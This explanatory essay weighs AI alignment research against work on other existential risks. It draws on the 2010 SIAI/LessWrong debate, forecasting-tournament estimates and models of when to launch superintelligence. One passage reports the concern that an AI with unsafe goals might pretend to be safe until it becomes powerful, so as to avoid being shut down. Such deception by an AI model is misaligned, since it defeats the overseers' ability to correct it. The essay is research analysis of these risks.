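# Friendly AI research or other existential risks: dividing effort when time may be short

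## What is being traded off, and how the question arose

Some dangers could kill every human being or ruin civilisation for good, and few people work full time on preventing them. An organisation that employs some of those people has to decide which danger they should study. If it has money for one more researcher, she can work on making advanced AI safe or on another threat to humanity's survival, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, but time she spends on one is not available for the other. The organisation also does not know how many years remain before advanced AI arrives. That number determines both how much time there is for another catastrophe to happen first and how long researchers have to produce something useful on AI safety.

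People argued publicly over this choice in 2010. The organisation in question was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples include a virus with long latency and high mortality, an asteroid several kilometres across, and a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem it was given. A limited nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, and a world war with conventional weapons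 both fall outside the definition because humanity could recover from either. An event that left survivors would still count if they had no prospect of ever rebuilding.

Bostrom also tied the idea of existential risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to base decisions on the best estimate available when they make them. The "other risks" in this debate are the existential risks whose main cause is something besides AI acting against human interests.

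Advanced AI is AI that exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess, but a system that outdid human experts at research, engineering and law would. Older texts call roughly the same thing "superintelligence" or "the Singularity", but they often also mean an "intelligence explosion", which may or may not accompany advanced AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who used the term for his 1965 proposal that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would keep finding more improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

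Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI with benevolent goals that stay stable as the system improves itself. Most people now call work towards it alignment research. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the stability with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. They expect AIs with most kinds of goals to protect those goals in the same way, if they can foresee what changes to their own code will do. On this view, adding a conscience afterwards is the wrong design, and the hard part is to find, among all the minds that could be built, one that prefers to be Friendly in the first place. A fixed list of rules would also be inadequate, because an AI that kept the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

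A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when advanced AI arrives, and T is the number of years until then. For example, someone who gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within forty has stated two points on this distribution.

### What the Institute set out to do

The 2010 paper is the Institute's short statement of its case. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that an AI could be dangerous through indifference, because an AI with almost any goal has uses for the energy and raw materials that humans need to live. An AI with unsafe goals might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. They also thought the final stage of AI development could be fast. They believed software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies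 at high speed. A global treaty to restrict the technology looked hard to enforce, given what AI could offer to whoever had it, so the Institute's main approach was to promote Friendly AI.

The paper treats the date of an intelligence explosion as unknown. It argues that because nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, nobody could have much confidence that one would arrive within a few decades, and it cites how badly the researchers behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference had underestimated the problem. But it does not rule out unforeseen advances, and it concludes that, given the stakes, it seems best to "allow for the possibility of medium-term AI development" when planning for safety. This is much weaker than a prediction that AI is coming soon. It supports having somebody work on the problem now, but it doesn't establish how many people should.

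The Institute did not have many. It was "too small to carry out all the needed research", in the authors' words, and hoped to seed research programmes that others would take up. They listed four:

- the theory of systems that rewrite themselves and keep their goals
- emulations of the brains of particular people whose motives are known
- models of how AI and its risks might develop
- better institutions, including better forecasting and ways to avoid an arms race

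They expected that learning how to reduce the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer, so they favoured early work whose benefits would compound.

In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that February, the Institute listed four full-time employees, paid from $36,000 to about $80,000, and a Fellows programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Together these came to only roughly $400,000 a year. At that scale, one more researcher is a sizeable part of the whole effort, so it matters a lot if she is working on the wrong thing.

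Yudkowsky and colleagues do not compare AI with any other existential risk in the paper. For example, they do not weigh a year of work on AI against a year of work on pandemics. They invite cost-benefit analyses of ways to reduce the risk from AI, and refer readers to a 2007 article by Jason Matheny for the tools to apply such analysis to human extinction.

### The dispute of August 2010

Outsiders were already having trouble judging the Institute. In July 2010 a commenter on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010) said that Friendly AI was not suited to the evaluator's standard methodology, and that even defining the right questions would be a big step. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, agreed.

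The argument then moved to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning where Yudkowsky and many of the Institute's supporters wrote. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, the contributor XiXiDu (2010) complained of estimates that rested on other estimates, "a castle in the air", and had no outside review. XiXiDu also reported that educated people outside the forum said there were too many open questions to concentrate on the Institute's scenario and neglect nearer risks that might also wipe everyone out. One supporter, who claimed to be only upper middle class but had covered more than 3 percent of the Institute's operating costs that year, replied with a long list of reasons for donating. This supporter thought the Institute very likely to fail and described it as what remained "after a long process of elimination".

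On 17 August multifoliaterose (2010), in *Other Existential Risks*, turned this general unease into a definite charge. The post attributes two claims to the Institute:

1. At the margin, an organisation with the Institute's resources can best prevent existential catastrophe by promoting research on Friendly AI, working against unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought.
2. Donating to the Institute is the most cost-effective way for a donor to reduce existential risk.

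multifoliaterose inferred both claims from the mission statement and Yudkowsky's writings, rather than quoting them, and asked the Institute to confirm or qualify each. The rest of the post deals with claim 1, except the part about rational thought.

Multifoliaterose argued that any case for claim 1 has to compare quantitatively the effects of working on AI with the effects of working on other existential risks. As far as multifoliaterose knew, the Institute had published no analysis of either. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's researchers, had closed its 2009 Singularity Summit with a back-of-the-envelope calculation that put the risk from AI at 7 percent, which the reporter guessed meant the chance of the world ending. The article gives no figure for any other risk, but it is a quick and unfriendly account of one talk and may have left things out.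 A similar request for numbers appeared in the discussion of *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which XiXiDu (2010) published on 1 November. It asked for a comparison with other existential risks and for formulas with variables, so that readers could put in their own values.

In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose conceded that claim 1 is true if Yudkowsky was right to predict a superintelligence "in one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that", but could not find a detailed reason to expect one so soon. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Institute's paper, offered some reasons in the comments, including that the time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI up to then. He put "a good chunk of probability mass" on the next one to ten decades. That range is very wide for anybody deciding what a researcher should do for the next five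 years.

Supporters of the Institute had other arguments as well. multifoliaterose answers five and thinks none of them sufficient:

- Advanced AI will probably arrive soon.
- A Friendly AI would greatly reduce all the other existential risks.
- Humanity has to build a Friendly AI sooner or later if it is to survive in the long run, so there is no avoiding the work.
- Risks from advanced technology get less than their share of attention, so extra effort should go there.
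- Most of the other risks, nuclear war included, are very unlikely to kill everyone and so are not really existential.

Commenters also disagreed about whose judgment to trust. XiXiDu had asked why so many well-known people who understood the subject were not alarmed, and Yudkowsky's first reply was, in effect, that they did not reason as well as LessWrong did. multifoliaterose took this as an argument from authority and brought up Alexander Grothendieck, among the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his institute in 1970 to found an ecological group concerned with human survival and was ineffective in politics. Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had appealed to skill at weighing evidence, not brilliance. They had a point, but neither quality is a substitute for the missing comparison.

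At the end of the post, multifoliaterose concluded that the Institute could credibly make claim 1, but not with confidence, and that the best course for the moment was probably to gather more information about all the existential risks. In February 2014, multifoliaterose added a note at the top saying that the Institute, by then called MIRI, had changed substantially and that the criticisms no longer applied to it. The note gives no details, so it doesn't show whether anyone had produced the comparison in the meantime.

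### Three different questions

Claim 1 concerns only the marginal effort of one organisation with certain resources, so it could be true even if some other risk turned out to be larger than AI. People on both sides of the dispute tended to confuse it with a claim about which risk is largest, though the two are easy to distinguish. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk*, a set of frequently asked questions from Bostrom's group at Oxford, has separate entries on which risks are biggest, what should be done, and how the reader can help.

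Which risk is largest depends on how probable each catastrophe is and how much it would destroy. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end. He placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Yudkowsky rates AI far higher. The online companion to the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares on the subject takes up the question *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* Part of the answer is that private companies are not racing to build ever larger nuclear weapons, and that nuclear war would be much more likely if they were. This is a reason to think the danger from AI is large, but it does not by itself show where an organisation should send its next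 researcher.

How best to divide effort depends on marginal value, the good done by one more unit of effort given the effort people are already making. Work on a small risk may have a higher marginal value than work on a huge one, if a modest programme could nearly eliminate the small risk and nobody can influence the huge one. Bostrom calls a risk more serious, other things equal, if it is probable and if human action can change that probability. One commenter on *Other Existential Risks* separated these two considerations, and suggested that AI might be the best place for the next dollar even if it was not the biggest danger, because so little money and interest had gone into it. Yudkowsky, replying to XiXiDu, likewise said that a donor should give everything to the cause with the highest marginal expected utility per dollar, unless the donor is rich enough to lower that figure by giving.

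What this particular organisation should do also depends on its staff and its reputation. Four people who know decision theory and computer science might do more good on AI than on pandemics, even if pandemics were the better cause for almost everyone else. The organisation's reputation, however, could be a reason for it not to work on AI. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post that multifoliaterose listed as related, argues that donations to the Institute made extinction more likely, because Yudkowsky's grander statements put people off the whole subject. A reader could accept that and still believe that AI was the largest risk and the best use of the next dollar, in which case the dollar should go to somebody else working on AI.

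## How much danger comes before advanced AI, and how much comes with it

Some dangers, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth, add up because each year brings another chance of disaster. The danger from advanced AI comes mostly when somebody builds it. To compare the two, an organisation needs to estimate how much danger builds up before advanced AI arrives and how much comes with its arrival.

### State risks and step risks

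Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time humanity spends there. A step risk comes from a transition, such as building advanced AI for the first time. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one of a certain size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless somebody deflects it. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk, because a war could start in any year that they exist. A step risk poses no danger until the transition begins, and the total danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

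If advanced AI arrives in five years instead of fifty, humanity spends 45 fewer years exposed to state risks beforehand, but it still faces the full risk of the transition to AI. An organisation that expects AI soon therefore has a reason to worry less about asteroids and nuclear war, but not about AI.

This reasoning only works if the state risks end when AI arrives. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains why they might. Soon after the first superintelligent AI arrives, it will either have caused a catastrophe that leaves nothing more to lose, or be aligned and powerful enough to prevent the remaining catastrophes. But if the yearly risk of nuclear war stayed the same after AI arrived, humanity would have gained nothing from its arriving early.

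The danger that comes with advanced AI isn't fixed. People with fifty years to work on alignment will probably get further than people with five, so advanced AI may be more dangerous if it arrives early.

### Adding up the danger over T years

The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per year that a catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Suppose that λ is the same every year. Cut the T years before AI into n equal slices. The chance of a catastrophe in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), and the chance that a catastrophe comes before AI does is

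P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT).

When λT is small, P(T) is almost the same as λT, and waiting twice as long roughly doubles the danger.

The figures that people most often use for λ come from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at 1 in 10. Humanity has to survive both AI and all the other risks, so if the two dangers are independent, 5/6 = 9/10 × (the chance of surviving the other risks). That chance is then 92.6%, which puts the other risks at about 7.4% per century and gives λ = −ln(0.926)/100, or about 0.077% a year.

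At that rate, the accumulated danger is about 0.4% over 5 years, 1.5% over 20 years and 6% over 80 years. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is about 26 times the 5-year figure, between six and seven times the 20-year figure, and larger than the 80-year figure.

In the example, everything except AI is a state risk with a constant rate, but McAleese sorts Ord's figures differently. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and the sum of all natural risks. McAleese counts only these as state risks, and they total about 0.003% a year, less than a twentieth of the rate in the example. Nearly all the remaining non-AI risk comes from engineered pandemics (1 in 30), unforeseen human-made dangers (1 in 30) and other human-made dangers (1 in 50). McAleese counts these as step risks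 because they would come with new technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

That seems only partly right for engineered pandemics. Inventing the methods is a step, but once many people can use them, each further year brings another chance that someone will. In that case the true hazard rate would start below 0.077% and rise later, so the example would overstate the danger of a short wait.

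### Where the estimates come from

There are no past extinctions from AI or engineered viruses to count, so estimates of these risks come from judgment. Ord's estimates are one person's judgment, and he asked readers to take them as showing the right order of magnitude rather than a precise probability. His 1 in 10 for AI already allows for the considerable effort he expects people to put into making AI safe. McAleese notes that the figure would be far higher without that effort.

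Other people break the event into parts. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Rose Hadshar lists in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, multiplied four probabilities:

- 65% that building AI systems capable of seeking power becomes possible and affordable by 2070
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive
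- 65% that some of the unsafe ones then seek power in ways that do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars

The product of the four inputs is about 14%, while Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of extinction by 2070. Multiplying separate inputs makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but each input is still a guess.

Surveys and individual estimates differ widely. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, according to *High risk, low reward* by the philosopher David Thorstad. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by then. For AI alone, the estimates that Hadshar collected range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%. These estimates use different dates and definitions, but not different enough to explain a 20,000-fold range.

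The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the others were experts, mostly from universities, laboratories and think tanks. They first forecast alone, then argued in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then argued again after the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

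Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the winners, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. Each participant also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and earned more for predicting them accurately. Participants could also win prizes for good written arguments.

The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for risk by 2100 beside Ord's figures. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and include collapses that leave survivors who can never rebuild, so they should be somewhat higher.

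| Source of danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Everything | 9% | 1% | 17% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Those who specialised in AI gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction across all sources of danger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Even on nuclear war, the experts' median for extinction was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters', according to a reader who had gone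 through the institute's full results.

The institute ran a separate survey on pandemics after the tournament because its funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous information. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophe and reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially about that risk.

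Participants in the tournament were paid to argue with one another for four months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since the right answers would not be known any time soon. It also reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

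Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and Hadshar points out that there is little evidence their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This would be strong evidence for the low numbers if reciprocal scores, which measure this skill, track accuracy, but nobody yet knows whether they do over such long periods. The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting one another, which may only show that they talk to each other a lot.

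Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that half of the experts dropped out partway through. One reader also pointed to a survey of the general public in which asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An institute staff member replied that the institute's participants were probably less prone to this because they were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute hadn't tested it.

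Participants also made all these forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those who argued that progress in AI would stall had much less evidence than is available now.

### What the disagreement does to the comparison

The next table applies the accumulation formula to the tournament's figures instead of Ord's. It again removes AI's share from the total, and it uses the 78 years between the tournament and 2100. The experts' row is rough because the median for AI comes from AI specialists, while the total comes from experts of all kinds.

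| Figures used | λ per year, without AI | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 80 years | From AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.077% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6% | 10% |
| Ord, with only McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Tournament experts | 0.040% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 0.38% |

Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but in every row that danger is larger than the danger from other risks over 20 years. The people with low estimates for AI mostly have low estimates for the other risks too. So an organisation that has already decided to work on extinction and expects AI within 20 years can say which danger is larger without settling whose absolute estimates are right. Over 80 years, the answer depends on whose estimates it uses, since the experts' estimates for AI and for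 the other risks are about equal, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI is lower than their estimate for all the other risks combined.

The last column probably understates the step for anyone planning for a particular arrival date, because it also covers the possibility that advanced AI doesn't arrive this century. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

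The disagreement has a much bigger effect on the choice among the other risks. Ord's figures make engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen. An organisation assigning one researcher to a risk other than AI would therefore choose biosecurity on Ord's figures and nuclear war on the superforecasters'. The two also differ on how AI compares with nuclear war. AI is 100 times as dangerous on Ord's figures but only about five times on the superforecasters', which contradicts Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural risks.

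The superforecasters' medians for pathogens, nuclear war and natural events add up to only about 0.09% by 2100, but their total leaves about 0.62% for everything except AI. This gap may be an artifact of the method, since medians don't have to add up and the institute asked about the total separately. If it isn't, most of the non-AI danger comes from sources that nobody named, and it is hard to see what a specialist could do about those.

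The tournament also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI. Asked how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on the risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, though they thought it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

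### Catastrophes that people recover from

An organisation that wants to prevent mass death would rank the risks by the first column of the superforecasters' table, where nuclear war comes first, while one that counts only permanent losses would use the second, where AI comes first. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that roughly 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with 1 in 80 for engineered pathogens and 1 in 6 for AI (1 in 4 using the AI experts' figures). These ratios leave out disasters in which more than 5,000 people survive but never rebuild, and it is harder to estimate how often those would happen.

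Multifoliaterose replied to supporters of the Singularity Institute who set nuclear war aside in 2010 that a disaster is existential if it permanently stops humanity from reaching a far better future. A LessWrong commenter then showed why permanence matters so much, using Bostrom's claim that, on a utilitarian count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If a disaster would delay space colonisation by 10,000 years, cutting its probability by ten percentage points saves 1,000 years on average, which is worth only as much as cutting existential risk by 0.0001 of a percentage point. On that view, work against nuclear war is worth very little unless civilisation might never recover.

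JoshuaZ and Carl Shulman debated at length whether industrial civilisation would recover after a collapse. JoshuaZ pointed out that people have already used most of the oil and much of the coal that is easy to reach, so a society thrown back to Bronze Age or late Roman technology might not find enough cheap energy to industrialise again. Shulman answered that such a society could grow biomass for fuel and build hydropower. He thought humanity would probably recover, though he was not very confident. JoshuaZ granted that the survivors would have a small advantage, because they would find copper and aluminium already extracted from ore.

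Another commenter, ewbrownv, thought the scenario came from fiction. No society with colonial-era technology has ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level, and more advanced societies have more substitutes. If they lose nuclear power, they can burn oil, gas or coal, and if they lose those, they still have rivers and wind. To stop a recovery, a disaster would have to kill more than 99% of people and keep the rest from forming towns for a couple of generations, which ewbrownv considered about as plausible as outright extinction.

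JoshuaZ objected that societies at lower levels of technology did slide backwards, so the record since colonial times may be the wrong one to use. That record is also short, and it includes nothing like a collapse of every industrial society at once, which would leave no neighbours to trade with or learn from. Shulman's answer is tentative, and the arguments on either side don't seem to support a firmer one.

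The difference between a recoverable disaster and a permanent one also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than a war that killed 99%, because it would also destroy all the generations that could have followed. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works with a model in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

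v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this is only four centuries' worth, so extinction is little worse than a disaster that takes several centuries to recover from. If r is 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand centuries' worth.

People who believe the present risk is high can still hold that extinction is vastly worse, but they must accept that the danger will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks there is little support for it. Anyone who expects an aligned AI to end the other risks relies on a version of the same hypothesis.

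### Whether a later arrival would be safer

McAleese asks whether building superintelligent AI later would raise or lower total existential risk. The answer depends on whether another year of alignment research would reduce the step risk (the risk from the transition to superintelligent AI itself) by more than another year of waiting would add from other sources. A small organisation can't choose when superintelligent AI arrives, but it has to compare the same two quantities.

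McAleese guesses that the risk from a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would be 50%, because it could be 90% or more with no alignment work and might be Ord's 10% with a great deal of it. Alignment progress could slow down as researchers use up the easier ideas, or speed up as more researchers join and the systems they study become more like superintelligent AI. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out and that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

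By comparison, the state risks add 0.003% a year, about 300 times less. If these were the only considerations, delaying AI would be worthwhile for as long as alignment research kept making progress. McAleese thinks even a 1,000-year delay would add little state risk.

The other step risks make the answer less clear. By Ord's estimates, they total about 8% this century, nearly as much as AI. If AI came first and went well, it could help with the others, so humanity would face only one dangerous step on its own instead of several. This is an argument for developing AI sooner, but doing so would leave fewer years for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers Bostrom's differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. McAleese also warns that a delay could make AI more dangerous, because cheaper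 hardware would let more groups build it, including groups with no money for safety.

McAleese leaves the question of the other step risks fairly open, but the estimates favour delay. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, each year of delay adds less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk, while a year of alignment research removes a whole point. Delay would increase the total risk only if alignment research were more than ten times slower than McAleese assumes, or if most of the other danger fell within the years of the delay.

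Ord's guesses can be compared with the worked example. If AI arrives after 5 years, the step risk on McAleese's line is 45%, and other risks have added 0.4%. After 20 years, the figures are 30% and 1.5%. After 50 years, the step risk is close to zero and other risks have added nearly 4%. On these assumptions, AI is the larger danger if it arrives early, because other catastrophes have had less time to happen and alignment research has had less time to reduce the step risk. But the comparison depends on the assumption that the step risk falls by one percentage point a year, which has no data behind it.

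Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the same trade-off mathematically and mentions a simple 2021 model by Binder. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. With McAleese's figures, the chance that AI goes well starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a year, which is initially a proportional rate of 2% a year. Ord's background hazard is only 0.077% a year, so waiting is better in this model.

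Bostrom himself gets much shorter delays because the background danger he counts is the risk of death for people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average, so their mortality hazard is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, nearly all of it from ordinary illness and old age. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%.

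When waiting makes AI safer, he writes m₀ for the hazard before AI, m₁ for the hazard after a successful launch, p₀ for the initial chance of disaster and r for the rate at which safety work reduces it. The launch date that gives the most expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. With Bostrom's mortality figures, the best delay is about 9 years, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. If we instead use Ord's 0.077% as the background hazard and assume zero hazard after success, the same formula gives a delay of about 40 years and a remaining risk of 0.7%.

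So it matters a great deal whether ordinary deaths count against waiting. Bostrom leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also gives weight to future generations, but notes that on that view even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. An organisation whose aim is to prevent existential catastrophe should therefore use the small hazard rather than 2.5%. Bostrom's point that the hazard may not be constant is still useful to such an organisation. Systems just short of full capability could spread bioweapons or help to start a major war, so he expects that any sudden change in the death rate around that time would more likely be an increase.

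### The Great Filter

All of this assumes that the state risks are small, but one argument from astronomy suggests that they are not. Kenzi Amodei raised it in 2015 as an objection to Bostrom's book, and *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, summarises it. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among them. There must therefore be at least one step between the formation of a star and the colonisation of space that almost nothing gets past, which is called the Great Filter. If it is behind us, for example because life almost never begins, there is no cause for alarm. But some ways of reasoning from our own existence imply that it is more likely to be ahead, in which case humanity will probably fail at it like everyone else.

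A hostile AI of the kind Bostrom describes can't be the filter, since it would colonise space itself and be as visible as the civilisation it destroyed. If humanity would be fairly safe once it had a successful superintelligence, the filter has to come earlier. Amodei concluded that AI is less worrying than it looks and that earlier dangers are more worrying, especially unknown ones, because the known ones don't seem deadly enough to be the filter.

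Members of the reading group objected that an AI could destroy the civilisation that built it and then never expand into space, in which case AI could be the filter after all. They also argued that if we are living in a simulation, the empty sky is weak evidence about what happens to real civilisations. One member agreed that the known risks, even added together, are not deadly enough to be the filter, but took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. Another thought the origin of cellular life was the most likely filter.

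The third reply is the most persuasive, because a filter has to stop nearly every civilisation. If only one in a thousand civilisations at our stage survived the next 80 years, the hazard rate would be about 8.6% a year, more than a hundred times what Ord's figures imply. A reader who thinks a hazard that high is even slightly possible should raise λ somewhat. Giving it a 1% chance raises the expected danger over the next 20 years from 1.5% to about 2.3%, still well below Ord's 10% for AI.

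## How the outcome with AI changes the value of other work, and the reverse

Humanity has to survive the other risks until advanced AI arrives, and then it has to survive the arrival. Let b be the chance that another existential catastrophe comes first, and a the chance that AI causes one when it arrives. If the two are independent, the chance of getting through both is

P = (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose work on pandemics lowers b by one percentage point. P then rises by (1 − a) points, because preventing a pandemic only helps in the end if AI goes well. The rise is 0.9 points if a is 10%, but only 0.1 points if a is 90%, since AI would then later kill the people saved from the pandemic nine times out of ten. Someone who expects AI to go badly will therefore see little value in other work, even if they agree with others about how dangerous pandemics are.

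Work on AI loses value in the same way if another catastrophe is likely to come first. A one-point cut in a is worth (1 − b) points. On Ord's figures, b is only about 1.5% over 20 years, so the cut is still worth 0.985 points. The loss is serious only if b is very high. If one civilisation in a thousand survived the wait for AI, a one-point cut in a would be worth a thousandth of a point.

A larger risk may also leave more for researchers to remove. If a project can remove a fraction f of either risk, it gains f·a(1 − b) by working on AI and f·b(1 − a) by working on the others. The first gain divided by the second is

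[a/(1 − a)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)],

which is the odds of an AI catastrophe divided by the odds of another one. With b at 1.5%, AI work gains about 7 times as much if a is 10%, and about 590 times as much if a is 90%. The estimate of a has gone up ninefold, but the advantage of AI work has gone up 81-fold. This probably exaggerates the real difference, because people who put a at 90% usually think alignment is very hard, and the same project would then remove a smaller fraction of the risk.

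Progress on AI risk makes work on other existential risks more valuable, and vice versa. If alignment researchers cut the probability of an AI catastrophe from 90% to 10%, each percentage point cut from the probability of another existential catastrophe would be worth nine times as much as before. An organisation that expects other people to solve alignment has more reason to work on pandemics than one that expects them to fail.

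### Whether Friendly AI would end the other risks

The survival product leaves out everything that happens after AI arrives. This is reasonable only if a good outcome with AI would bring the other risks close to zero, which the Singularity Institute thought it might. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help people eradicate diseases and "avert long-term nuclear risks". In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) had explained how such an AI might get the power to do so.

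Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that a week of our time gives it about 19,500 years to think. It works out how proteins fold, orders proteins of its own design, and uses them to start building machines that assemble things atom by atom and can copy themselves (molecular nanotechnology). This is one route he happened to think of, and he supposes the AI would find a better one. He expects that a Friendly AI with such tools could solve nearly any problem that yields to moving atoms or to creative thinking. It might not cure cancer as a separate task, because it could make living cells programmable and deal with cancer, diabetes and obesity together.

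An AI this capable could still fail to end the other risks if it had rivals. Yudkowsky thought there might be a first-mover effect, where the future depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold, such as being able to improve itself faster and faster. He considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, but said he had no precise calculation to support this. If several governments instead have AIs of similar ability, a Friendly one could design vaccines for everybody but still be unable to remove other governments' warheads.

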